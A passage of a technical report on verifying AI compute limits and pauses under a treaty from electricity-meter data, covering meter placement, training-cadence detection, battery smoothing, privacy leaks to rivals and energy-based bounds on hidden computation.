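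If a company publishes the size of its model and its batches, a rival can instead calculate the speed of the whole cluster by putting those numbers into the formula, and then estimate utilisation from the number of chips.

As explained earlier, a slower meter can't hide the step time without also weakening the evidence of training. This trade-off matters less if the treaty already requires operators to declare the number of weights, the tokens per step and the hardware for each permitted run. The step time would then reveal little new, and the verifier could use it to help check the declaration. If Meta had declared Llama 3 but trained a model with twice as many weights, using the same chips and the same number of tokens per step, each step would have taken about 12 seconds instead of 6. But an operator could explain a longer step by claiming lower utilisation, so the verifier would need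 a separate estimate of how fast the chips were working.

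## One meter for a whole hall instead of one per rack

When many machines share a meter, it records the sum of their power. Simultaneous fluctuations add up in full, while those at unrelated times partly cancel.

Take a hall with 10,000 accelerators, each drawing 1 kW at full power and 300 W less while it exchanges results. If they all work on one training run, their power drops together, and the total falls by 10,000 × 300 W = 3 MW. Now suppose that each accelerator fluctuates by the same 300 W, but independently of the others. For independent fluctuations it is the squares that add, so the total fluctuates by about

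√(10,000 × 300²) = √10,000 × 300 W = 30 kW.

The total fluctuation of N machines grows as N if they are synchronised and as √N if they are independent. Here the synchronised swing is 100 times as large as the independent one, although each chip fluctuates just as much in both cases.

A large model usually occupies several chips, so the power draws of inference chips are not fully independent. If eight chips serve each copy of a model, the hall has 1,250 independent groups. Each group's draw fluctuates by 2.4 kW, and the hall's total fluctuates by about 85 kW. The table uses this assumption to show how many synchronised chips would produce a swing as large as the background.

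| Accelerators behind the meter | Background fluctuation | Job with a swing of the same size | Share of the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (one modern rack) | 7 kW | 24 chips | 33% |
| 1,000 | 27 kW | 89 chips | 9% |
| 10,000 | 85 kW | 283 chips | 3% |
| 100,000 | 268 kW | 894 chips | 0.9% |

A detector could find smaller jobs than these, because a training cadence is concentrated near one frequency while the background is spread over many. The table therefore doesn't give detection limits, but it does show how detection gets harder. A job on a few dozen chips is obvious on a rack meter but easily missed in the total for a hall. The signal from a run on several thousand chips, a treaty's main concern, exceeds the background even in the largest hall.

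### Measurements on real clusters

Measurements on small clusters confirm that the power swings of synchronised machines add in full. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of the processors and GPUs every tenth of a second on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. The standard deviation of the total power rose in proportion to the number of servers, both when they fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion weights and when they trained an image generator. The standard deviation covers whole sessions, including pauses to evaluate the model, so it doesn't isolate the cadence.

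Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, report that the swing grows in proportion to the number of GPUs and can reach tens of megawatts in a single data centre. The 30% drop assumed above may be too low. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) put the drop for an H100 at about 80%, and estimate that the power drawn by a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW each time the chips communicate.

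The evidence on independent machines is less direct. Vercellino and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Patel and colleagues measured power in cloud data centres at several levels, from single GPUs to rows of racks. Training peaked within about 3% of the available power because the servers peaked together. Inference servers also had high individual peaks, but their combined power left a margin of about 21%. The difference would make sense if inference servers rarely peaked at the same time, but the result doesn't test the square-root rule.

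### Which mixtures the site-meter study tested

The site that Kimpson and colleagues simulated also had eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, each with 1.25% of the site's peak power. Leaving them out changed the tracker's detection rate by no more than two percentage points at any level of drift, which is unsurprising because the main job is 72 times as large as any other.

They also reduced the main run's share in steps from 90% to 20%, and the tracker still detected training in every record. This is limited evidence that it can detect a small main run, because it may well have been following a fine-tuning job instead. The power taken from the main run all went to the eight smaller jobs and none to inference, so when the main run had 20%, each smaller job had 10%. In the model, a fine-tuning job's power drops by about 80% when its chips communicate, compared with 30% for the main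 run. Each of the four fine-tuning jobs would therefore have swung by about 8% of the site's peak power, and the main run by 6%.

So the test shows that the tracker can distinguish a site full of training from one that mostly runs inference, but not that it can find a modest training run among a great deal of inference. In a separate test that comes closer to this case, one training run made up half the load and unrelated work made up the rest. All three comparison classifiers labelled every such record as training.

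They did not test a run that uses only part of a hall, such as a tenth, while the rest serves users. In the 10,000-chip example, that run would have 1,000 chips and a swing of 300 kW. If the other 9,000 chips work in independent groups of eight, their combined fluctuations are about 80 kW, and the run would probably stand out. If they all rise and fall together, their fluctuations reach 2.7 MW, nine times the run's swing. The simulation matches the second case because it models inference as a single large service. Real services are probably closer to the first, but measuring how far inference servers fluctuate together would do more to settle whether such a run can be detected than improving the detector again.

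A cap on individual runs is harder still to check from a hall meter. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the operator is allowed to carry out two runs of 6 × 10^25 in the same hall but not one run of 1.2 × 10^26, though the total computation is the same. Two runs usually have different step times, so the record should contain two cadences. But the tracker returns only the best path, and its score doesn't depend on the size of the swing, so it would report training in both cases.

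A verifier could search separately for a second cadence, but this might fail if the two runs train similar models on the same hardware. With cadences of 0.90 and 0.91 Hz, the runs would drift in and out of phase every 100 seconds, and random variation in step length would blur even that pattern. Rack meters would make it much easier to tell the runs apart, because all the racks in a run share irregularities that differ from those of the other run.

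### Cooling, power supplies and daily demand

A hall meter may also cover equipment that does no computing. Li and Li (2025), in *AI Load Dynamics*, describe an industrial design with 7.4 MW of computing equipment that draws about 10.5 MW in total, including cooling. If the computing equipment swings by 30%, the meter records a swing of 2.2 MW, or 21% of its reading. (Vercellino and colleagues think that cooling and similar loads may be less than 10% of the total at the most modern large sites.)

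Cooling mainly interferes with the slow cadences of some very large runs. A meter that covers only the supply to the racks would avoid this problem. It would also help verify a pause in all work. Some of a site's load continues after the computing stops, and *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) includes such a baseline in its model of a data centre. A site meter would therefore not fall to zero during a pause, and the verifier would need to know how much power to expect.

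Power supplies have the opposite effect, removing fast detail and leaving slow changes. Li and Li attached current probes to both sides of the power supply in a desktop computer with one consumer GPU. When training paused to save its progress, the GPU's current fell from a peak of 25 to 30 amps to almost nothing within milliseconds. The power supply partly smoothed such changes, and after a sudden drop the current took at least a few mains cycles, or roughly 50 milliseconds, to settle. Smoothing on that scale would blur the short operations that reveal a model's architecture in measurements taken beside the chip, but would hardly affect a pattern that repeats every second.

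The square-root rule breaks down for slow changes, because a large service's users tend to be awake at the same time. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at an inference site with 284 servers, using their server recordings and published data on when users send requests. When 40% of the servers were busy on average, the site drew 0.39 MW, with a standard deviation of 0.11 MW. If the servers had become busy and idle independently, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.02 MW. Requests rose in the morning and fell late in the evening across the whole site, so adding servers would not smooth the daily cycle.

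This daily cycle is a bigger problem than the rapid fluctuations for a verifier watching for power to drop when a pause begins. The simulation can't show how a cadence would appear at the site meter, because it runs in one-minute steps and leaves out cooling.

### Power smoothing for the benefit of the grid

Operators have their own reasons to remove the training swing before it reaches a hall or site meter. Choukse and colleagues explain that rapid, regular changes in demand can set off oscillations in the grid. Long transmission lines respond below 1 Hz, neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, and turbine shafts from about 7 Hz upwards. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a site's power changes and how strongly it oscillates within a range such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. According to Jensen and colleagues, some proposed data centres have already been rejected because of the instability that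 training can cause. An honest operator may have to smooth its load, so a treaty could hardly treat smoothing as a sign of cheating.

#### Batteries in the racks

Jensen and colleagues built a device that combines a battery with an electrical filter and sits between a rack and the rest of the building. The battery charges when the rack's power drops and discharges when it rises, so the building's supply changes only gradually. If the grid allows the load to change by a fraction β of its rated power per second, the battery suppresses fluctuations faster than

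f = β / 2π.

The researchers designed for a limit of 10% per second, which gives a cutoff frequency of about 0.016 Hz. Above the cutoff, the fraction of a fluctuation that remains is roughly 0.016 Hz divided by its frequency. For the 0.9 Hz cadence this is 1.8%, so the 3 MW swing would shrink to about 53 kW. A run with Llama 3's cadence of 0.17 Hz would keep about 9% of its swing, or 280 kW.

Whether a verifier could still detect the run depends on what else the meter records. If every rack has the same device, the fluctuations from inference shrink too and, as with averaging, training stands out as much as before. Rounding would not erase a swing of 53 kW, which covers about 18 levels on the 12-bit meter described earlier. But fluctuations from cooling pumps and other loads without a battery do not shrink, and they might hide the swing.

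No one has published a test of the tracker behind such a device. Jensen and colleagues' prototype supplies only 10 kW. They tested it on a scaled-down recording of a large training job and on a server with two old GPUs.

#### Batteries at the site

A battery at the grid connection may remove less of the swing. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites an estimate that one type can compensate for only 40–60% of the fluctuations, depending on the state of the grid. That would leave 1.2–1.8 MW of the 3 MW swing. In the site-meter simulation, losing half the swing hardly affected the tracker.

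#### Where the meter would have to sit

A large enough battery could flatten the load completely. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could then put its meter, or a second one, between the battery and the accelerators, where the power still swings. The verifier could also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps to cancel those swings.

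With a battery at the site or on a row of racks, the verifier still needs only a few meters. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes storage inside the racks as the most developed equipment-level option, but the verifier would then have to put a meter inside each rack. A hall of 10,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would need 139 meters, and the operator would lose the privacy of a single reading for the whole hall.

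Some smoothing happens inside the chip, so a meter records smaller power swings wherever it is placed. NVIDIA says its GB200 can limit how fast its power draw rises and falls, keep it above a set minimum and delay the drop when work stops. Choukse and colleagues built a program that steadies a GPU's power draw by giving it extra arithmetic whenever its activity falls.

Filling the gaps with extra arithmetic wastes energy, which may limit its use. In one small test, Jensen and colleagues' device used 19% less energy than this method. If cost leads operators to choose batteries instead, a well-placed meter could still record the full swing in power.

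### One reading a second, on the chip and at the site

At one reading a second, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2% accurate using chip counters, while the tracker using a site meter detected only 33% of training runs. This suggests that taking readings less often does much more harm when one meter covers a whole site, but the experiments differ in nearly everything else.

| | Counters on each chip | Meter for the whole site |
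|---|---|---|
| What the verifier reads | Nine signals from every chip | One power reading |
| Length of record | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Source of the data | Real machines with up to eight GPUs | Simulated site |
| Share of training detected | 98.9% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.06% | 1% |
| Method | Classifier trained on labelled examples | Search for a steady rhythm |
| Trust required | The operator's machines report honestly | All the power passes through the meter |

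Part of the gap comes from the tracker, which is poorly suited to slow readings. The chip classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the same kinds of work.

There is still good reason to expect the two kinds of coarsening to compound. The chip classifier can use other counters to make up for the missing cadence, and a fast site meter can record the cadence itself, but a slow site meter can do neither. In a hall of 10,000 chips, the counters supply 90,000 numbers a second, compared with one from the site meter.

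A fair test would use the same workloads for both. Vercellino and colleagues have published power recordings with ten readings a second. Researchers could add many of these together to simulate a hall, keeping the servers of each training job in step and shifting the inference recordings in time by random amounts. They could then lower the reading rate before and after the addition and measure the information lost from each change separately. The largest recorded job used only 64 GPUs, so the result would still depend on how they scaled it up.

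### What rack meters would give away

With a fast meter on every rack, a rival could work out which racks belong to the same training run, because their power draw rises and falls together. The rival could then count the racks to get the number of chips, since most racks hold a fairly standard number. A hall meter gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips, because the rival has to guess how much of the power goes to other work. A better chip count would also let the rival estimate the size of the model and its batches more accurately from the step time.

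Several months of per-rack readings would show how the company divides its machines between projects. A rival could see that one run had gained 20 racks, that another had ended early, or that a group of racks had moved from training to serving users. Differences in timing between racks might also show how engineers had split a model among them, though no experiment has tested this at the rack level.

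Rack meters would also make single-rack failures easy to count, which would reveal how reliable the hardware is, how many spare racks the operator keeps and how long repairs take. A hall meter hides these failures only partly. Li and Li give the power of a rack with 72 GPUs as 132 kW, which is 1.3% of a 10 MW hall. If the rest of the load is steady, the loss of one rack appears as a small drop in the total. If the rack belongs to a large training run, the whole run may stop until engineers replace the rack, and the meter then records a drop of several megawatts. In both cases, the rival learns that something has stopped but not which rack failed.

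The operator wants to keep the layout of a job secret, but the verifier needs it to tell one large run from two smaller ones. A compromise could be to put one meter on each group of racks that the operator declares as a single run. If the power draw of two groups rose and fell at exactly the same irregular intervals, they would probably belong to the same run. The verifier would learn the size of each declared run without following individual racks. But the operator would have to keep its runs within fixed groups, which is awkward when engineers reassign machines every week.

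Even a total for a hall may be more than a company wants to release. Vercellino and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their sites' loads because they consider this sensitive business information. A hall meter that samples quickly would still reveal the step time of the largest training run.

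## Energy reported by the quarter-hour, hour or year

Reporting energy every 15 minutes, or less often, removes almost all of the training cadence from the data, even when each step lasts ten seconds, so Kimpson and colleagues' tracker would have no cadence to follow. The readings still show how much electricity the site uses, how this varies over a day or a month, and when large workloads start or stop.

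### Daily patterns in training and serving

At hourly resolution, a large training run looks like a factory that operates day and night. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, thousands of chips work close to full power for days or months. But the run stops after faults and while it saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint), and the site's power can then fall within seconds towards the 20–25% that idle equipment uses. Jensen and colleagues write that checkpoints, restarts and faults interrupt large clusters every few minutes, often unpredictably. A site that serves users follows the daily cycle described earlier and a weekly one.

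Data from real clusters fit this description only loosely. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses power measurements from a cluster of 448 GPUs at MIT, where jobs longer than a day took up 70% of the GPU time. The load had hardly any daily rhythm. For forecasts up to a day ahead, assuming that the power would stay at its latest value worked better than repeating the previous day's pattern. But the load still varied widely because many separate jobs shared the machines. It averaged 31 kW, peaked at 66 kW and once changed by 28 kW within five minutes. Every two to five weeks the cluster emptied for about a day, probably for maintenance.

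Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, estimated the hourly power of 155,410 GPUs that the Chinese company Alibaba used to train models and serve users over 185 days. Power averaged about 56 MW, and the gap between the highest and lowest hour of a day averaged 3.4 MW, or 6%. Li had usage records but no meter readings, and assumed that a GPU serving users draws at least 43% of its rated power even when it is not very active, which makes the estimated daily cycle smaller. In the inference-only site that Vercellino and colleagues simulated, the standard deviation of power was about 28% of the average.

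A flat load is therefore weak evidence of training, and an irregular one is weak evidence of serving.

### How much a stop changes the reading

The table assumes a site with 10,000 H100s that draws 10 MW when working and 2.2 MW when idle. Chaudhary and colleagues put an idle H100 at about 100 W, compared with a rated 700 W, so the idle chips account for 1 MW. The other 1.2 MW is an assumed figure for processors, network equipment and cooling. For each resolution, the table shows how far a complete stop would lower a single reading, if the stop falls within as few readings as possible.

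| Each reading covers | 30-second checkpoint | Two-hour restart | 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 39% | 78% | 78% |
| 15 minutes | 2.6% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 0.65% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 day | 0.03% | 6.5% | 78% |
| 30 days | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 1 year | under 0.0001% | 0.02% | 6.4% |

### Could a verifier still recognise training?

No published study appears to have tested how reliably power readings distinguish training from serving at 1, 15 or 60 minutes. One-minute readings would probably work best of the three, because they still show checkpoints as deep, sudden drops. A service with many independent users is unlikely to lose most of its load for half a minute. In 15-minute and hourly readings, a checkpoint's effect is too small to tell apart from ordinary fluctuations. The verifier would have to rely on the daily cycle and on longer stops, and would need days or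 weeks of data to do so.

Hourly average power might not reliably distinguish training from inference. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a classifier could separate them using hourly averages alone, because training averages about 90% of its peak power and inference about 50%. But the researchers chose the inference figure themselves, and a busy inference service might draw as much power as a training run.

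A proper test would need months of power data from sites whose work the researchers know. Operators rarely release such data, but researchers could construct it from recordings of individual servers. For serving, *From Servers to Sites* (2026) offers a method that learns from measured recordings how GPUs switch between reading prompts, generating text and idling, then produces power profiles for a whole site under new traffic. For training, researchers could combine the server recordings that Vercellino and colleagues published with a realistic schedule of faults and checkpoints.

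Both groups of simulated sites should have the same average power, so that the classifier can't use it to tell them apart. They should also include hard cases, such as inference on stored documents and halls that train and serve models at the same time. The researchers would average each record over 1, 15 and 60 minutes and measure the detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms per site per month. The classifier would have to work on sites absent from its training data. Repeating the test with a day, a week and a month of readings would show whether a longer record can make up for less frequent readings.

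### Checking a pause with hourly readings

A pause that stops all work is much easier to check. Suppose the example site has agreed to stop at noon and its meter gives these readings.

| Hour | Metered energy | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00–12:00 | 10.0 MWh | 10.0 MWh |
| 12:00–13:00 | 3.0 MWh | 2.2 MWh |
| 13:00–14:00 | 2.2 MWh | 2.2 MWh |
| 14:00–15:00 | 2.4 MWh | 2.2 MWh |

The site used 0.8 MWh too much in the hour after noon. Full operation adds 7.8 MW to the idle load, so the excess is equivalent to stopping about six minutes late (0.8 / 7.8 of an hour). This delay may be innocent, since a job may need to save its progress before it ends.

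The extra 0.2 MWh after 14:00 is harder to interpret. The whole site could have worked for a minute and a half, about 256 chips could have worked for the full hour, or the cooling system could have used more power on a warm afternoon. One-minute readings would expose a site-wide burst, because the power would jump to 10 MW. They would not help much in detecting the 256 chips, which add a constant 0.2 MW at every resolution.

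If the verifier knows the idle load only to within 0.2 MW, those chips could work through the entire pause unnoticed. Over 30 days they would do as much work as the whole site does in about 18 hours. To narrow the margin, the verifier could measure the idle load under supervision at the start. But if some chips secretly work during that measurement, the expected figure will be too high from then on. Switching the chips off would be safer, because it would remove 1 MW of idle power and any chip that came back into use would add its full draw to the reading.

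The size of the drop also depends on how heavily the site was used before. On the MIT cluster, average power was only about 70 W per GPU. Yao and colleagues assumed that an idle GPU draws 40 W, so stopping all jobs would reduce average GPU power by only 43%. A treaty that required a fixed percentage drop would be unfair to lightly used sites.

A sudden drop at the grid connection doesn't prove that computing has stopped, either. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes faults after which data centres in Northern Virginia switched to their own backup supplies. In July 2026, one fault took more than 3 GW of data-centre load off the grid. A meter at the grid connection would have recorded a steep fall, although much of the computing may have continued. The pause check therefore needs a meter on the backup supply too, or one where both supplies reach the machines.

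If the pause forbids only training, the verifier has to distinguish the energy used by a hidden training run from the energy used for serving. In Li's fleet, a run on about 4,400 H100s would add roughly 3.4 MW, no more than the ordinary difference between day and night. Comparing the same hour on different days would help, because a continuous run raises power use in quiet hours as well as busy ones. But the fleet's weekly average grew by 39% during the six months, in steps, as Alibaba added capacity. A hidden run could look like one of those steps unless the verifier knew how many chips had arrived.

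### Comparing declared and metered energy

When no pause is in force, a verifier can compare the metered energy with what the declared work should have used. Each hour's difference is uncertain, but a hidden job increases the difference in every hour it runs.

Suppose that the estimate for a 10 MW site is typically wrong by 0.5 MW in any one hour. If the errors are independent, the average over 100 hours is wrong by about

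0.5 / √100 = 0.05 MW,

which is the extra power of about 64 working chips. Real errors tend to persist, however. In Yao and colleagues' day-ahead forecasts, the errors in successive hours had an average correlation of 0.90. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further hour, 100 hours are worth only

100 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 5

independent ones. The error of the average is then about 0.22 MW, or 280 chips. The forecasting errors come from a different task, so this is only an illustration of how much persistence can matter.

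Collecting data for longer doesn't reduce a consistent error. Vercellino and colleagues cite Nvidia documentation that suggests GPUs' own power readings can be off by up to 5%. If the operator bases its declaration on those readings and they are all 5% too high, the declared figure will be 0.35 MW above the 7 MW that the chips actually use. That would leave room for about 450 undeclared chips. Checking a sample of servers against an independent meter would be more useful than a longer record.

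A verifier could also ignore the declaration and learn from past readings what is normal for the site. This works badly when an honest operator changes how it uses its machines. Yao and colleagues trained one of their models mostly on data from before the MIT cluster became busier. The range it predicted should have contained the power 90% of the time, but in later months it did so only 63% of the time. A verifier who investigated every reading outside the range would have investigated a lot of innocent activity.

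Adjusting the range according to the errors of the previous 14 days raised the figure to 87%. This correction is sensible for a grid operator but risky for a treaty, because after two weeks of a hidden run the range would have adjusted to include it. It would be better to change the expected load only when the data centre's operator declares new work or equipment and the verifier has checked it.

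### Starts, stops and other leaks

Hourly energy data show when a large job starts or stops if that job uses most of the site's power. At the MIT cluster, changes in the number of GPUs assigned to jobs explained only 31% of the variance in five-minute power changes. The rest came from jobs already running. A verifier or rival who counted every jump in power as a new job would often have been wrong.

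At a site with one dominant run, even energy totals over long intervals can reveal the run's timing. If a rival can predict the total to within 1% for any given stopping time, it can place a single stop at the example site to within about 1.3% of the interval. That is less than a minute for an hourly total, 18 minutes for a daily one and nine hours for a 30-day one. An annual total would date the stop to within five days if nothing else had changed all year. In practice, many things change in a year, and a single total cannot separate their effects. The table gives a more realistic picture of a site with one large run at a time.

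| What a rival wants to know | Hourly totals | Daily totals | Monthly totals | Annual totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a large run | To within minutes | To within about an hour | Roughly, if little else changes | Hidden among the year's other work |
| Restarts | Most that last several minutes | Days with long stops | Only unusually long stops | Hidden |
| How busy the site is | Each hour | Each day | Monthly average | Annual average |
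| Start of a major project | Visible | Visible | The month, if it is large enough | Perhaps a change from the previous year |

Longer reporting intervals do little to hide how busy the site is. If the example site averaged 8 MW over a year and was always either fully busy or idle, it was busy for about (8 − 2.2) / 7.8 = 74% of the time. Energy totals don't directly reveal how efficiently each job used the chips, which is the more valuable figure for a competing engineer. Any series of totals also reveals expansion. Monthly readings would make the growth of Li's fleet obvious, while two annual totals would show that it had grown but not the individual steps.

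Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, found that detection of a household appliance declines once the reading interval exceeds half the time the appliance stays on, the rule mentioned earlier. Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, tried to infer eight characteristics of about 1,200 Austrian households from a single week of readings. Lengthening the interval from 15 minutes to an hour made little difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score for identifying homes with more than two residents fell from 0.57 to 0.54. Most scores dropped considerably as the interval grew from two hours to a day, then levelled off between one day and seven. These figures don't transfer directly to data centres. The classifiers learned from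 many similar homes whose characteristics were known, and no comparable collection exists for AI sites. A household appliance is also one of many loads on its meter, whereas a large run may account for most of the load on its own. A ten-minute stop at the example site would lower an hourly reading by 13%, even though Eibl and Engel's rule implies that detection declines at intervals above five minutes.

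### Data that utilities and governments already collect

Utilities already collect readings at these intervals. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* reports that most smart meters record electricity use every 15 minutes to an hour. Fergus and Chalmers (2020) write in *BMI* that meters in the United Kingdom send readings every half hour, and Radovanovic and colleagues note that EU rules require a resolution of at least 15 minutes. These sources mainly concern homes, but a utility probably measures a 10 MW customer at least as carefully as a house.

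Hourly reporting under a treaty might therefore reveal little to a rival who already has access to the utility's records. However, a verifier could not use those records instead of its own meter, because the monitored state usually has jurisdiction over the utility.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, as adopted in 2024, requires much coarser reporting. Once a year, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report each site's total energy use and the energy used by its computing equipment to a European database. The public sees only combined figures for each member state and for the EU, while the Commission and national governments must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The underlying directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

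A treaty verifier with access to the individual reports could look for large discrepancies between a site's declared size and its annual energy use. A separate figure for computing equipment would make this comparison clearer by excluding cooling and electrical losses. But each report covers the previous calendar year and is due in May, so energy used in January would not appear until 16 months later. The annual total is also weak evidence of whether a site observed a short pause. If the example site ignored a 30-day pause completely, its total would be about 7% higher than if it had complied, and ordinary changes in demand could easily account for that difference. The published national totals would not help a verifier check a single site, but a rival would also learn very little from them.

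Operators could also share a plan of their future electricity use. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers*, published in September. Their scheme has three steps:

1. The grid operator calculates a set of power schedules that the grid can safely support. Any weighted average of those schedules is also safe.
2. The data-centre operator arranges its training and inference to stay within these limits. It sends back its planned power use and the periods in which checkpoints may occur.
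3. The grid operator checks that the grid can cope with the plan, even if the timing of checkpoints or the supply of renewable energy differs from the forecast.

The grid operator doesn't receive a description of the models or jobs, and the data-centre operator doesn't receive a full model of the grid. Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of two power networks, one based on New York's.

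The scheme assumes that the data-centre operator reports its plan honestly, so by itself it verifies nothing. Under a treaty, the plan could serve as a declaration to check against readings from an independent meter. This would show whether the site had used the planned amount of energy at the planned times, but not whether it had used it for the declared work.

The plan would also leak information that past readings do not contain. A rival could learn that a large run was about to begin, and the checkpoint periods would confirm that the site was training. Grid operators need this advance notice, but a verifier who receives only hourly energy does not. The data centre's operator could therefore leave the checkpoint periods out of the treaty version and disclose the planned energy for each hour after that hour has passed. It could give the verifier a sealed copy beforehand so that it could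 not rewrite the plan in the meantime.

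## Energy totals as a check on a compute cap

To check a compute cap, a verifier has to convert energy into operations. The following estimate is an illustration and not a published result, though its inputs come from published figures. Suppose a site full of H100s draws 50 MW for 90 days. It uses

50 MW × 90 days × 24 hours = 108,000 MWh, or 108 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

If each chip accounts for 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, that is enough for about 77 million chip-hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that measures computing capacity in H100s, gives the chip's speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the site would complete

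77 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The site could therefore have reached a cap of 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a site that drew 5 MW would have fallen far short.

The 40% is close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of how AI companies will use their chips, assumes the same figure. The 1.4 kW is less certain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover the other equipment and by about 1.14 for cooling and electrical losses. For an H100 rated at 700 W, this gives 1.45 kW. In a separate estimate of peak demand at newer sites, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses instead of 1.14.

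Servers tend to draw less power than their rating. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined measurements of a server with eight H100s with published benchmark data. Even in demanding training jobs, average power was at most 76% of the server's 10.2 kW rating, or about 0.97 kW per chip before cooling. The table shows how the choice of power figure changes the estimate for 108 GWh.

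| Basis for the power per H100 | Power per H100 | Estimated computation |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure used for the 10 MW site in earlier examples | 1.0 kW | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Measured servers, plus 14% for cooling and losses | 1.1 kW | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Assumption above | 1.4 kW | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Rated servers, plus 40% for cooling and losses | 1.8 kW | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

These estimates differ by less than a factor of two, but they all depend on the operator running ordinary training at ordinary efficiency, which a treaty verifier can't assume.

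### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

Baker and colleagues describe converting a chip's power use into a number of operations by multiplying its power at each moment by the operations it gets from each joule, then adding up the results over time. The operations per joule are difficult to determine because they depend on the number format, the values in the calculation, how much data moves to and from memory, the clock speed, the cooling and the wear on the chip. Baker and colleagues think that a verifier could model this figure fairly accurately for a known type of work. Without knowing the type, the verifier might be left with several possible totals, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was running inference.

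In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much this matters in the worst case. Their hidden-compute bound, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the machine could complete in the same period at full speed in the declared number format.

The derivation starts by dividing the energy among its uses:

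total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

Overhead is the energy the machine uses regardless of how much it computes. The verifier knows the total energy and the declared number of operations. It knows the energy per declared operation only within a range, from r_low to r_high, and the overhead only within a range of width D.

An honest operator might have needed r_high for every declared operation and had the highest overhead, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level. But the declared work might really have needed only r_low per operation, with the lowest overhead. The difference is energy that the verifier can't account for. If C is the machine's capacity and h is the fraction of it that the declared work uses, the difference is

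(r_high − r_low) × hC + D.

Let q be the least energy that a hidden operation could need. Dividing the unexplained energy by q gives the largest possible number of hidden operations, and dividing that by C gives the energy limit:

h × (r_high − r_low) / q + D / (qC) = sh + b

Here s is the uncertainty about the energy of declared operations, relative to the energy of a hidden operation. The second term, b, is the uncertainty about the overhead, relative to the same energy.

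Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, so at most 1 − h is left. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, it can amount to no more than (1 − h)γ of capacity. The smaller of the two limits applies:

β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

### The worst case on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the inputs on an Nvidia A100. Energy per operation is in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

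| Input | How they obtained it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation (r_low to r_high) | The same 16-bit matrix multiplication with different data | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| Least energy per hidden operation (q) | The extra energy as they added 8-bit operations to a ten-second test | 0.51 pJ |
| Uncertainty in overhead power | 25 readings in five idle states, with a 5% allowance for meter error | 41.2 W |
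| Peak speed | Nvidia's published figures | 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit, 624 trillion in 8-bit |

From these,

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

γ = 624 / 312 = 2.

The two limits move in opposite directions as declared use increases.

| Declared use (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
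| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, at 42% declared use, hidden work could reach 1.16 times capacity, nearly three times the declared work, without the energy total exceeding what an honest operator might have used. Hidden work can exceed capacity because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, and the chip does twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time.

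This already assumes that the verifier has another way to confirm the number format of the declared work. Energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 pJ across the formats that Kimpson and colleagues tested, mostly because of the format.

The worst case of 1.16 is too pessimistic in some respects. It requires every unknown to take its least favourable value at once, which may be impossible for any real schedule of work. The 0.51 pJ comes from artificial operations that computed nothing useful. The chip also ran below its published peak speeds, and using the measured speeds instead would lower the worst case to 0.91.

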